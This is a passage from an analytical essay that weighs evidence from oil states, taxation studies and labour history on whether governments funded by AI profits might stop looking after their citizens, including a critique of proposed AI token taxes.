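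Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) tested whether people demand representation when taxes take more of their income, or only when taxes rise relative to the services they get. Ross found support only for the second. A government that taxes heavily but provides good schools may therefore face less pressure than one that taxes lightly and provides few services.

### Does it matter where the money comes from?

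The political scientist Kevin Morrison argued in 2009 that oil revenue is one form of non-tax revenue, alongside foreign aid, the profits of state companies and borrowing. In his view, such money stabilises whichever regime receives it, whether a dictatorship or a democracy. A dictator can spend it on the poor, who might otherwise revolt. A democratic government can use it to tax the rich less, which reassures them, as Dunning described.

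Morrison's data covered 118 countries between 1973 and 2001, where non-tax revenue paid for 27% of government spending on average. A fall in non-tax revenue from the 90th percentile to the 10th made a change of regime 2.3 times as likely in a dictatorship scoring −7 on the Polity scale, and almost 13 times as likely in a democracy scoring +7. He also found that democracies with more non-tax revenue collected less income tax, and that dictatorships with more of it spent more on health, education and welfare.

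If Morrison is right, AI profits that reached the American government would help keep the country a democracy. But he calculated non-tax revenue by subtracting taxes from spending, so his measure includes whatever a government borrows. Lenders avoid governments that seem about to fall, so political trouble could reduce measured non-tax revenue, and the loss of revenue would then appear to have caused the trouble. Gaps in the data of the kind Lall found are another reason for caution.

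Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, disagree with Morrison. Earlier datasets often combined the taxes oil companies pay with everyone else's, so a government funded by oil companies could appear to be funded by its citizens. Using a new dataset that separates the two, Prichard and colleagues conclude that resource wealth harms democracy over the long term, in autocracies and democracies alike, mainly by changing where governments get their revenue. Their conclusion about democracies is the most direct challenge to the finding by Wiens and colleagues that existing democracies are safe.

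The 2014 working paper by Prichard, Salardi and Segal, which has the same title, estimates the size of the effect. Non-tax revenue averaged 22% of GDP in Nigeria and 1.5% in Senegal. The paper's two preferred methods imply that, over the long term, a country with Nigeria's level of non-tax revenue would score 31 to 43 points lower on a 100-point democracy scale than an otherwise similar country with Senegal's. A dictatorship with very little non-tax revenue had a 4.2% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, compared with 1.6% for one with non-tax revenue of 10% of GDP.

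Those numbers depend heavily on the method. Prichard and colleagues also ran their data through the model that Haber and Menaldo used to argue against a resource curse. Non-tax revenue still did harm in that model, but the coefficients imply a gap of only 5 to 7 points between Nigeria and Senegal. With simple fixed effects, the estimate was not statistically significant. The working paper's results for democracies ranged from clear harm to none, depending on how it defined democracy and which revenue it counted.

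If citizens demand a say because they pay taxes, countries that collect more tax should be more democratic, whatever they earn from oil. Prichard and colleagues found no consistent sign of this, which is the most important result for the AI argument. Depending on the method, more tax revenue went with more democracy, less democracy, or no clear change. In some versions of one model, higher taxes helped both dictatorships and democracies survive, as expected if rulers simply benefit from having more money. That pattern disappeared when the model included fixed effects.

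Non-tax revenue seems to harm democracy, but the harm may come from what rulers do with the money rather than from citizens not being taxed. Prichard and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the complicated relationship between taxation and democracy. High tax revenue can mean that citizens have struck a bargain with the state, or that they are afraid of it.

The type of tax may matter too. Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, found that tax revenue, unlike non-tax revenue, was positively linked to accountability, and that direct taxes accounted for most of the link. People notice an income or property tax more than a sales tax included in the price.

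### Experiments with taxpayers

Because countries differ in so many ways, some researchers study individuals instead, whom they can assign to groups at random. In the largest test, *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property-tax campaign in Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government ran the campaign in neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. For most residents, the campaign was the first time the state had registered them or collected a formal tax from them.

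In the neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the campaign neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, a rise of 31%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income.

It is less clear that people changed their behaviour because they paid. If only the new taxpayers had responded, more than 40% of them would have had to take part because of the tax, so some people who paid nothing probably responded too. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also came to think that the government was more capable and would provide more. Weigel suggests that people think a state is worth petitioning if it can send collectors to every door. This would not apply in a rich country, where people already know that the state can find them.

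Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) tested the effect of the money's source more directly, with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia. In an awareness campaign about the district budget, Paler randomly varied whether participants thought of the money as their own taxes or as a windfall from outside. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent government. But the windfall group seemed to become about as willing to act once they learned how the government was spending the money. If so, publishing the accounts could partly replace taxation as a way of motivating citizens to hold their government to account.

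Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson (2022) proposed in *Owning It* that people hold leaders to account for money they feel they own. Taxes are an obvious source of that feeling, because people dislike losing money they have held. But in experiments in Ghana and Uganda, participants often felt that oil and aid money belonged to them too, and those who felt this more strongly demanded more of their leaders. In related survey experiments in the same countries, de la Cuesta, Milner, Nielson and Stephen Knack (2019) found that people were as ready to demand accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

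Together, the experiments make it plausible that taxing people leads some of them to watch their government more closely, though other things can do the same. They measured what citizens did over weeks or months, and could not measure whether a national government gave anything up in response. They also all concerned people who began to pay tax or to think about it, whereas AI would take tax bills away from people who have voted and complained about governments all their lives. Those habits may outlast the taxes that helped to create them, at least for a generation.

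Wanting a say in government is also different from being able to insist on one. English parliaments could refuse the king money, but an American employee cannot easily refuse to pay income tax, because the employer deducts it before paying the wage. People in rich countries today get most of their fiscal leverage less directly, from the incentive Drago and Laine describe for a government to invest in people whose earnings it taxes. None of these experiments tested that incentive, which is the one AI threatens most.

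### What governments live on now

Most rich countries raise about half or more of their revenue by taxing work. The table gives rounded figures from the Congressional Budget Office for the American federal government and from the OECD for its members, including their local governments.

| Source of revenue | US federal government, fiscal 2025 | OECD average, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 51% | 24% |
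| Social security contributions and payroll taxes | 33% | 26% |
| Taxes on consumption and imports | 6% | 31% |
| Taxes on company profits | 9% | 12% |
| Property taxes and other | 1% | 7% |

Personal income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business income. If wages account for two-thirds of that tax in the United States, taxes on work raise about $3.5 trillion a year, or two-thirds of federal revenue. Consumption taxes also depend on work, because most people spend what they earn.

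Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could ever raise from labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so workers receive 1 − α. The term ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when workers earn 60% of national income, 26% when they earn 30%, and less than 10% when they earn 10%. The American federal government already raises about 12% of GDP from work, more than the last of these ceilings, so higher tax rates could not replace the revenue lost if wages fell that far.

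A fall in labour income would not necessarily bankrupt the state, however. American employees now receive roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits. If that halved, it would cost the federal government about $1.8 trillion a year. If the lost half all became taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax would bring in about $1.6 trillion.

The government would then have almost as much money as before, but companies would provide 40% of it instead of 9%. Real companies would find ways to pay less, and competition might turn much of the profit into lower prices. But the example shows that a government could replace nearly all of its lost revenue and still have much less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Writers on AI taxes often treat the loss of revenue and the loss of this incentive as one problem.

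### Would a token tax give citizens their leverage back?

Proposals to tax AI have multiplied. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. They also report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They justify such taxes as ways to discourage harmful activity, share out AI's costs and gains, and pay for regulators, but not as a way to give citizens influence over their government.

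The proposal by Irwin and colleagues comes closer to that concern. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and AI companies bill many customers by the token. Under a token tax, the companies would add a percentage to each of these bills and pay it to the government. The firms that run the data centres would check the companies' token counts and report the tax due.

Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, wherever the model runs. This is an advantage over a tax on profits, which companies can shift to countries with low rates. Kenya, for example, could tax its residents' use of an American model, and the company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers. This would weaken one of the threats AI companies could make against a government that depended on them.

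Irwin and colleagues use the oil precedent to argue that legislatures should pass a token tax before governments come to get most of their revenue from taxing AI capital instead of workers. After that, they write, governments will lose their incentive to look after citizens. (They also write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.) But if a token tax became a government's main source of income, the government would depend on AI for its revenue. By their own reasoning, passing the tax early would then secure the revenue without preserving the government's incentive to look after citizens.

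The tax would also not apply to most of the work that AI takes over, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption. They would exempt sales from one business to another so as not to discourage investment. An accountancy firm that replaced its bookkeepers with an AI system would pay no token tax on it, though a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay the tax. The exemption is sound economics, but it conflicts with the paper's other aim of removing the tax advantage companies gain by replacing people with AI.

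The tax would also raise little unless AI sales became enormous. If an AI company sold $70 billion worth of tokens a year, a 10% tax would bring in $7 billion, or about 0.1% of federal revenue, even if businesses were not exempt. At that rate, replacing the $1.8 trillion in the earlier example would take $18 trillion in taxable sales, more than half of America's present GDP. A broad consumption tax, such as the value-added tax that most rich countries already have, would raise more because it would also cover the goods and services that businesses make with AI.

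Whether a consumption tax gives citizens leverage depends on where they get the money they spend. People who live on their own savings or shares would still be funding the government. But suppose the government pays a citizen $20,000 a year and collects $2,000 of it back in tax when she spends it. This is equivalent to paying her $18,000 and collecting nothing. She appears in the accounts as a taxpayer, but the government would lose no money if she disappeared. Tax statistics could therefore still show substantial revenue from citizens long after they had stopped funding the state.

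### Living on the state's money

People who lose their economic power to AI may turn to the state to restore it, but that makes them depend on the state just as it has less reason to listen to them. If the government distributes most of the wealth that AI creates, it can threaten to cut off its critics. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden. They still recommend a progressive tax on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

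A good reply is that voters can control money they did not pay in taxes, because influence depends on who can remove the government. The US Constitution lets the government spend money from the Treasury only if Congress has approved it by law, whether the money comes from a tax on AI companies or a tax on wages. Norwegians vote on what to do with oil income they did not earn, and Alaskans punish politicians who cut their oil dividend.

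American pensioners are the best evidence for the reply, because depending on the state made them more demanding. Many live mainly on Social Security, the federal pension, and they are among the hardest voters to ignore. Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the programme made them politically active by giving them time, income and a benefit to defend. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to early-retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0.

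But pensioners paid into Social Security for decades and feel they have earned it. People who had never worked might not feel the same about an AI dividend, although the experiments in Ghana and Uganda suggest that a sense of ownership does not require having paid. A government could encourage the feeling by giving each citizen a named account in a public fund, or avoid it by paying the money as a grant at the discretion of officials.

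Pensioners also have allies in their children, who expect to draw the same pension, and workers' taxes pay for most of it. If nearly everyone lived on payments from AI profits, the recipients would be an overwhelming majority of voters, so the payments should be very hard to abolish through an election. But if a government ignored the election, the recipients would have much less power to resist than pensioners do now.

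The reply therefore works only as long as votes decide who governs, so it doesn't apply in a dictatorship. In China, personal income tax already supplies only about 8% of tax revenue, much less than value-added tax or the tax on company profits, so citizens have little direct fiscal leverage to lose. Their government still needs them to produce and buy the things it taxes, but AI could end its need for them as workers well before its need for them as buyers.

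## Why do some oil-funded rulers provide for their people and others not?

A government that ignores its citizens' opinions may still give them schools, hospitals and jobs. Omanis cannot vote out their sultan, but everyone in Oman has access to health care and education, according to UNICEF's *Children in Oman*. Equatorial Guinea is also an oil-rich autocracy, and most of its people have stayed very poor. This difference matters for AI because Drago and Laine expect states that get their income from AI to neglect their people as the worst oil states do.

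### Two opposite predictions

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) point out that scholars disagree sharply about how oil affects welfare. Beblawi and other rentier-state theorists expected rulers to buy loyalty with broad benefits, while researchers who model dictatorship mathematically expect rulers to keep the money within a small circle.

The modellers' reasoning is close to Drago and Laine's. Suppose a school programme costs $100 million and eventually raises people's incomes by $400 million. A government that taxes incomes at 30% gets back $120 million, so the schools pay for themselves. A ruler who lives on oil and levies no tax gets nothing back. He may also worry that educated people will organise against him.

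Most statistical studies seem to support the modellers, finding that countries with more resource income spend less on health and education, have higher child mortality or enrol fewer pupils. But most of these studies compare countries with similar GDP per head, and oil itself raises GDP. If oil lifts a country's GDP from $3,000 to $15,000 per head, such a study compares its hospitals with those of countries that reached $15,000 through decades of industrial growth. It would be fairer to compare them with the hospitals the country would have had at $3,000. Eibl and Hertog cite a few studies that avoid this mistake and find that resource income improves health and education on average.

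### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per head in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Eibl and Hertog report that between 1971 and 2010 child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

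Those are different measures. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, and child mortality counts deaths before the fifth, so child mortality is always at least as high. Eibl and Hertog also appear to have swapped the labels. Oman's infant mortality was 157 in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, according to FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, which republishes World Bank data, while IndexMundi's *Oman* gives its child mortality in 1971 as 216. The figure of 109 for Equatorial Guinea matches its child mortality. The table compares each measure separately, using FRED's figures for infants and UNICEF's for children under five.

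| Deaths per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Before first birthday, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Before fifth birthday, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 |
| Before fifth birthday, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 |

Equatorial Guinea's rate in 2010 was eight or nine times as high as Oman's, although the published figures imply 12 times.

The comparison also favours Oman because it began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea became a big producer only in the mid-1990s. It is fairer to compare the first 15 years of each country's boom. Infant mortality in Oman fell by 62% between 1967 and 1982. In Equatorial Guinea it fell by 35% between 1995 and 2010, according to FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea*, although vaccines and cheap treatments were by then much easier to get. Oman did far better with its oil, but the contrast is less extreme than the one Drago and Laine quote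 from Eibl and Hertog.

### How Oman changed course

Oman had oil before its ruler provided much for his people. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, hated debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education.

By then he was fighting a rebellion that had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and set out to overthrow all the Gulf monarchies. Many of their followers cared more about hunger than Marxism, and they could see people in neighbouring oil states growing richer. When a second movement attacked the army in the north in June 1970, British officials and members of the Omani elite feared that the government would fall. Qaboos deposed his father the next month with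 British help.

Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. The country had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975. British diplomats reported that civilian government was winning Dhofaris back, and by 1976 the army had defeated the rebels.

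Eibl and Hertog's account of Qaboos's motives is unusually credible because it relies on confidential British reports from the time. According to these reports, Qaboos believed he had to develop the country quickly to keep it stable. But oil income was also growing fast, so he could afford more than his father. Infant mortality had already fallen by 31% in the 1960s under his father, if estimates from a country with so few clinics are reliable. It fell faster under Qaboos, by 47% in the 1970s and 64% in the 1980s.

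The threat of revolution persuaded Said's son and foreign protectors to remove him, though it did not change Said's own mind. Similarly, in Abu Dhabi in 1966, Sheikh Zayed replaced a brother who was reluctant to spend the emirate's oil money. In both places the people benefited because someone in the ruling family feared losing everything and was able to act.

### When generosity pays

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-funded rulers provide for their people when they face an organised mass movement that wants to take over the central government. Without such a movement, Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to enrich themselves and their allies. They expect separatists to have less effect, because better hospitals do not satisfy people who want their own state. They also expect less effect from plots within the elite, because a ruler can buy off a few generals without providing for the public.

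A simple calculation shows why the threat matters. Suppose a ruler receives rents *R*, and that broad welfare would cost *s* and raise his chance of staying in power from *q* to *Q*. If he cares only about the money he expects to keep, welfare is worth its cost when

*Q* × (*R* − *s*) > *q* × *R*

Suppose a ruler collects $10 billion in oil rents and welfare would cost $2 billion. If a revolutionary movement has cut his chance of survival to 60% and welfare would restore it to 90%, he can expect to keep $7.2 billion with welfare and $6 billion without it, so he provides it. If he is already 95% safe and welfare would make him 98% safe, he can expect to keep $7.84 billion with it and $9.5 billion without it, so he keeps the money.

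Rulers without oil have the same motive but less money. They may have to choose between soldiers and schools, or tax the rich to pay for both, whereas Qaboos could expand the army and the schools together.

Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* tests this beyond Oman, using ratings by country experts to identify when a movement first posed a substantial threat to a government. It estimates how health and education would have developed without the threat, using trends in countries that did not face one. It counts a country as oil-rich if it consistently earned at least $500 per head from oil. The table gives the average effects over the 15 years after a threat emerged. Access to health care and to education is scored from 0 (at least three-quarters of people lack decent basic provision) to 4 (fewer than 5% lack it). Effects on enrolment are in percentage points.

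| Movement's aim | Oil-rich? | Access to health care | Access to education | Primary enrolment | Secondary enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the government | Yes | +0.25 | +0.22 | +9.7 | +15.0 |
| Take over the government | No | −0.01 | −0.09 | −5.9 | −0.5 |
| Separate from the country | Yes | +0.06 | +0.36 | −8.9 | +0.4 |
| Separate from the country | No | +0.05 | −0.12 | +11.5 | −5.5 |

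Only oil-rich countries that faced a movement to take over the government improved on all four measures. Their gain of 15 points in secondary enrolment is large, but their gains in access are modest, at about a sixteenth of the scale.

These averages come from only 7 to 16 oil-rich countries that faced such a movement, depending on the measure, and three to five that faced separatists. Such small numbers may be why separatism appears both to improve access to education and to reduce primary enrolment in the same group of countries. The main result held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, and a second statistical method gave broadly similar results. The main result applied to left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, but not clearly to religious or fascist ones.

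Rulers' own actions also affect the threats they face. Equatorial Guinea fits the theory, because Obiang has mostly faced plots by small groups rather than a mass movement. But repression may be why no mass movement has formed. If so, the rulers who can most safely neglect their people are those who crush opposition before it can organise.

Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's expectation that oil-rich rulers will be kleptocrats unless something threatens them. Eibl and Hertog assumed this in their theory and say they did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less welfare than states without oil. Their results are good evidence that threats can make oil-funded rulers more generous, but they do not show that such rulers neglect their people by default.

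Repression also increased after the threats appeared, in both oil-rich and oil-poor countries, so the generous rulers did not become gentler. Because a ruler may build a clinic and a prison for the same reason, better health care does not mean that people have gained a say in how they are governed.

### Do most people in oil states live in abject poverty?

Irwin and colleagues' claim about Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman goes further than that of Drago and Laine, who say that rentier states "in many cases" leave all but a few people in abject poverty. Drago and Laine's main example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

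Poverty is far lower in Saudi Arabia and Oman. *Poverty in the GCC countries 2010–2021*, a report by the United Nations' regional commission for western Asia (ESCWA), estimates that 13.6% of Saudi citizens were poor in 2021, down from 18.2% in 2010, as were 10.1% of Omani citizens. Among citizens of the other Gulf monarchies, the rate was 7.5% in Bahrain and below 2% in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

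Even those citizens were mostly not in abject poverty by the World Bank's measure. OGN News reported that ESCWA's poverty lines ranged from $4.60 to $14.70 a day per person, all more than twice the line used for Congo. The Saudi line was 5,394 riyals a month for a household, or about $1,440. Analysts have questioned the estimates, partly because Gulf citizens also receive free or subsidised services, but no plausible correction would raise the share in poverty from 13.6% to more than half.

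The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, but Venezuela is still a poor example of a ruler growing rich while the people starve. Chávez spent heavily on the poor while oil income was high. Mass poverty followed the collapse of the economy after 2013, when oil income also fell steeply.

ESCWA counted only citizens. Most Gulf monarchies publish no official poverty rate, and ESCWA's *SDG 1* (2020) notes that observers have seen poverty especially among foreigners.

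### Workers with no vote and citizens with little work

Foreigners make up about half the population of the six Gulf monarchies and nearly nine-tenths in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They do most of the work in the private sector, from building and cleaning to nursing and engineering, and the cities would stop functioning within days without them. Yet they cannot vote in national elections where these exist, and very few become citizens.

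Migrant workers have so little influence despite their usefulness because the government needs them as a group but hardly ever needs a particular one. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Several governments have loosened the rules in recent years, but a migrant who leads a strike still risks deportation, and recruiters can find a replacement in South Asia or Africa. People gain leverage from their work only if they can strike together and withstand the consequences.

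In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind of how people fare without ordinary jobs. Many of these public jobs are a way of sharing out oil money. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing. But people used to a government salary may refuse the wages that private firms offer, and they are vulnerable if the state stops paying.

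The Gulf is therefore a counterexample to the simplest version of the AI-rent argument, in which governments look after people because those people are productive. Migrants there produce a great deal but get little from the state beyond permission to earn a wage, while citizens, who may produce much less, get housing, health care and salaries because they are citizens. If AI systems took over the migrants' work, the citizens' position would not obviously change.

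But Gulf citizens probably kept some coercive leverage even as they lost much of their economic leverage. They staff the ministries and much of the army, and rulers feared their revolt in the 1950s and 1960s. Citizenship has also brought them far more benefits than voting has.

The Gulf states can also afford their system partly because it excludes so many migrants from its benefits, though those migrants at least earn wages to send home. If the United States lived off AI and copied that system, Americans might get a comfortable income from AI companies while people in Kenya or Bangladesh who had lost work to the same companies' AI got nothing.

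Governments can also keep benefits in place but reduce the number of people entitled to them by revoking citizenship. Since 2024, Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim on the state's benefits. Many of them were women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis.

### Can people rely on the threat of revolt?

Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, but they argue against relying on that fear under AI. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people and could take back what they had conceded, and AI might make revolt hopeless.

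Oman's case supports the claim that the incentive to neglect people remains, since the rebellion made it dangerous for the sultan not to provide schools but did not make schools profitable for him. But this is a weak reason to dismiss the threat of revolt, because elections also work by outweighing the incentive rather than removing it, as they do for American pensioners. If outweighing the incentive does not count as a solution, neither do the democratic institutions that Drago and Laine recommend.

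The oil record is most informative about whether rulers take concessions back. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government still provides generous services nearly half a century later. Eibl and Hertog explain that people come to depend on welfare programmes, and that cutting one gives the opposition a cause to rally around. Infant mortality in Oman kept falling through the 1980s, even though the oil price collapsed in the middle of the decade.

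Rulers have taken back some benefits. In 2020 Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance for public employees. Oman introduced a value-added tax in 2021. These measures cost people money, but neither government closed the schools or hospitals.

It is harder to tell whether the benefits last by themselves or because rulers still fear rebellion. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs after protests in Oman, and the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in extra spending. Vlaskamp (2025) notes in *Pathways to Instability* that earlier research links falling oil prices to instability in oil states, so rulers have reason to be careful even when money is short. Every Gulf ruler who kept his promises also had subjects who might have rebelled if he had broken them. The record is therefore good evidence against the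 view that rulers withdraw welfare as soon as a rebellion ends, but not evidence that they would keep paying if rebellion became impossible.

No oil state can show whether AI will make revolt hopeless, because every oil ruler so far has needed human police and soldiers. If AI did make revolt hopeless, Eibl and Hertog's own theory would support Drago and Laine's pessimism, because in that theory rulers are generous out of fear of revolt.

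However, large AI profits would also make welfare cheaper relative to a ruler's income. In the earlier example, a ruler who was already 95% safe would not spend $2 billion of his $10 billion to become 98% safe. If his rents were $100 billion and welfare still cost $2 billion, he could expect to keep about $96 billion with welfare and $95 billion without it, so it would be worth paying to reduce even a small risk. But if surveillance and drones made him 99.9% safe, welfare could add at most 0.1 percentage points to his chance of survival. That would be worth about $100 million, far less than the $2 billion cost.

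A token payment might not be enough to protect such a ruler if angry citizens still posed some risk. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but that a small transfer can trigger it. Whether citizens of an autocracy funded by AI would be comfortable or destitute could therefore depend on whether the cost of keeping them content or the danger of leaving them angry changed faster.

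## What can oil states show about a state that needs no workers or soldiers?

Oil replaces the taxes that citizens pay, whereas AI might also replace most of the work they do for a state. No oil state has been in that position, so oil can be a misleading precedent even where the evidence on oil is good.

### Where oil is too mild a precedent, and where it is too harsh

Oil frees rulers less than full automation would, because they still depend on workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had oil money, a large army and a feared secret police. When oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, exports almost stopped, and he left the country the following January. A ruler with automated oilfields and police could have waited for the strikers to go hungry. Even proof that oil does not harm democracy would therefore offer little reassurance about full automation.

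Oil also runs out, and its price swings. Both can help a ruler's opponents. Countries have tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked, and Venezuela's old parties lost support when oil revenue fell. AI does not run out, so the citizens of a state that lived off it could not expect the money to end. But a particular government's AI income could be less secure than income from an oilfield, because competitors may catch up and the chips need replacing every few years. On this point, judging by oil states would lead us to underestimate the danger if one country or company keeps a lasting lead, and to overestimate it if competition keeps destroying the profits.

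Foreigners pay for most oil, so an oil ruler can ruin the rest of his country's economy and still get paid. A government that taxed AI companies could not do that if the companies sold mainly to its own citizens and those citizens still had to earn a living. The comparison with oil therefore overstates the danger for the years when most people still have jobs. It probably understates the danger for a fully automated world, because there are now powerful countries whose governments answer to working voters. Those countries have sometimes pressed an oil ruler to accept an election defeat, as several did in Guyana, but there might be none left if AI freed every government from its workers.

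Finally, oil money doesn't make anyone outside the industry better at their job, whereas AI might make many workers more productive, at least for a while, which would increase their leverage. Suppose AI raises the number of patients a nurse sees in a day from 20 to 30. If she goes on strike, 30 people go without care instead of 20. But if the AI improves until it can treat all 30 without her, they will still get care when she strikes. The same technology can first raise people's leverage as workers and then remove it, so good outcomes in the early years would be poor evidence about later ones.

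### Coal miners and oil workers

Most research on oil and democracy is about money. In *Carbon democracy*, an article he later expanded into a book, Mitchell (2009) instead asked how many workers it takes to move a fuel and whether those workers can stop its flow.

In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries came to depend on coal from a few fields, which reached the cities along a few railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore cut off the supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. They worked in pairs underground with little supervision, and many of their strikes defended that independence. A wave of strikes in 1889 led the German emperor, Wilhelm II, to drop Chancellor Bismarck's hard line and support labour reforms. The next year, 260,000 mine workers in England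 and Wales stopped work. Mitchell argues that the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists to accept the welfare state and votes for all.

Oil comes to the surface under pressure, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if a strike closes one port. Mitchell compares the oil network to an electrical grid, which can send power around a blockage, whereas coal moved through a single main channel. He adds that American planners helped move western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners.

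Yet Mitchell writes that oil, like coal, "gave workers new kinds of power". In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline to the Mediterranean divided, and let no petrol out for two weeks. The company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and their leaders went to prison. Saudi oil workers held a general strike in 1956 and demanded a constitution and the right to form parties. The government imprisoned or deported their leaders.

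The Iraqi strikers had chosen a place where they could stop the oil, but they lost because their opponents had armed men who obeyed orders. Being able to stop production does little for workers whom a government can safely shoot or deport. If so, automating the police and army could weaken workers even in industries that still needed their labour.

Labban (2013), in *Mazen Labban on Timothy Mitchell's "Carbon Democracy"*, criticises Mitchell's larger claim about coal, observing that Mitchell denies that forms of energy determine politics after arguing at length that they do. The timing in Germany also fits the claim poorly. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, well before the strikes of 1889, and those strikes won labour reform. China mines about half of the world's coal under one-party rule. Coal may have given workers leverage, but it did not determine whether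 they could use it or what they would gain.

AI's supply chain resembles both of Mitchell's networks. If workers close one data centre, its owner can often send customers' requests to another, much as a shipping company diverts a tanker. But only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and they all rely on machines from one Dutch company. Workers at the factories or the Dutch company could do more damage by striking than most miners could. They are few, however, and most live in Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, so Americans or Kenyans could hardly count on them to strike for voting rights in other countries.

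### Do industrial workers bring democracy?

Mitchell chose his cases, but Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006 for *Who Revolts?* (2019) and recorded which social group dominated each one. Movements of industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, and more often than when there was no mass movement at all. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely succeeded, according to *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' summary for general readers.

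Workers might join in when a dictatorship is already failing, which would make them look more effective than they are. An earlier version of the study, *Who Revolt?*, included tests for this kind of problem, and the result for industrial workers held up particularly well. This is the best evidence that the people whom AI might replace have mattered to democracy. Jacobin's *To Save Democracy, We Need Class Struggle* (2019) similarly traces 150 years of democratic progress to poor people's ability to disrupt the lives of the rich.

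But industrial workers had two advantages whose effects are hard to separate. They could stop production, and they could coordinate through unions, foreign allies and political parties. Dahlum and colleagues emphasise the organisations. Automation would take away the power to stop production, but if the organisations mattered more, people without jobs might build substitutes for them. The failure of peasant movements and the position of migrant workers in the Gulf both suggest that doing essential work is not enough. Kurzman and Leahey (2011), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, propose a different social basis for democracy, the modern class of intellectuals, who have never been able to shut down an economy.

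The study also examines how countries become democracies, not whether they stay democratic. Industrial workers have become a small minority in most rich democracies, yet people in those countries still elect their governments. In the United States, for example, fewer than one in ten employees now work in manufacturing.

### Mass armies and the vote

Many countries gave ordinary people the vote during or just after a major war. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains this as a bargain. A government that drafts poor men needs them to fight hard, and it cannot easily check whether they do. It can promise them money, but they know it may break the promise once peace comes. The vote is harder to take back, and they can use it to award themselves the money.

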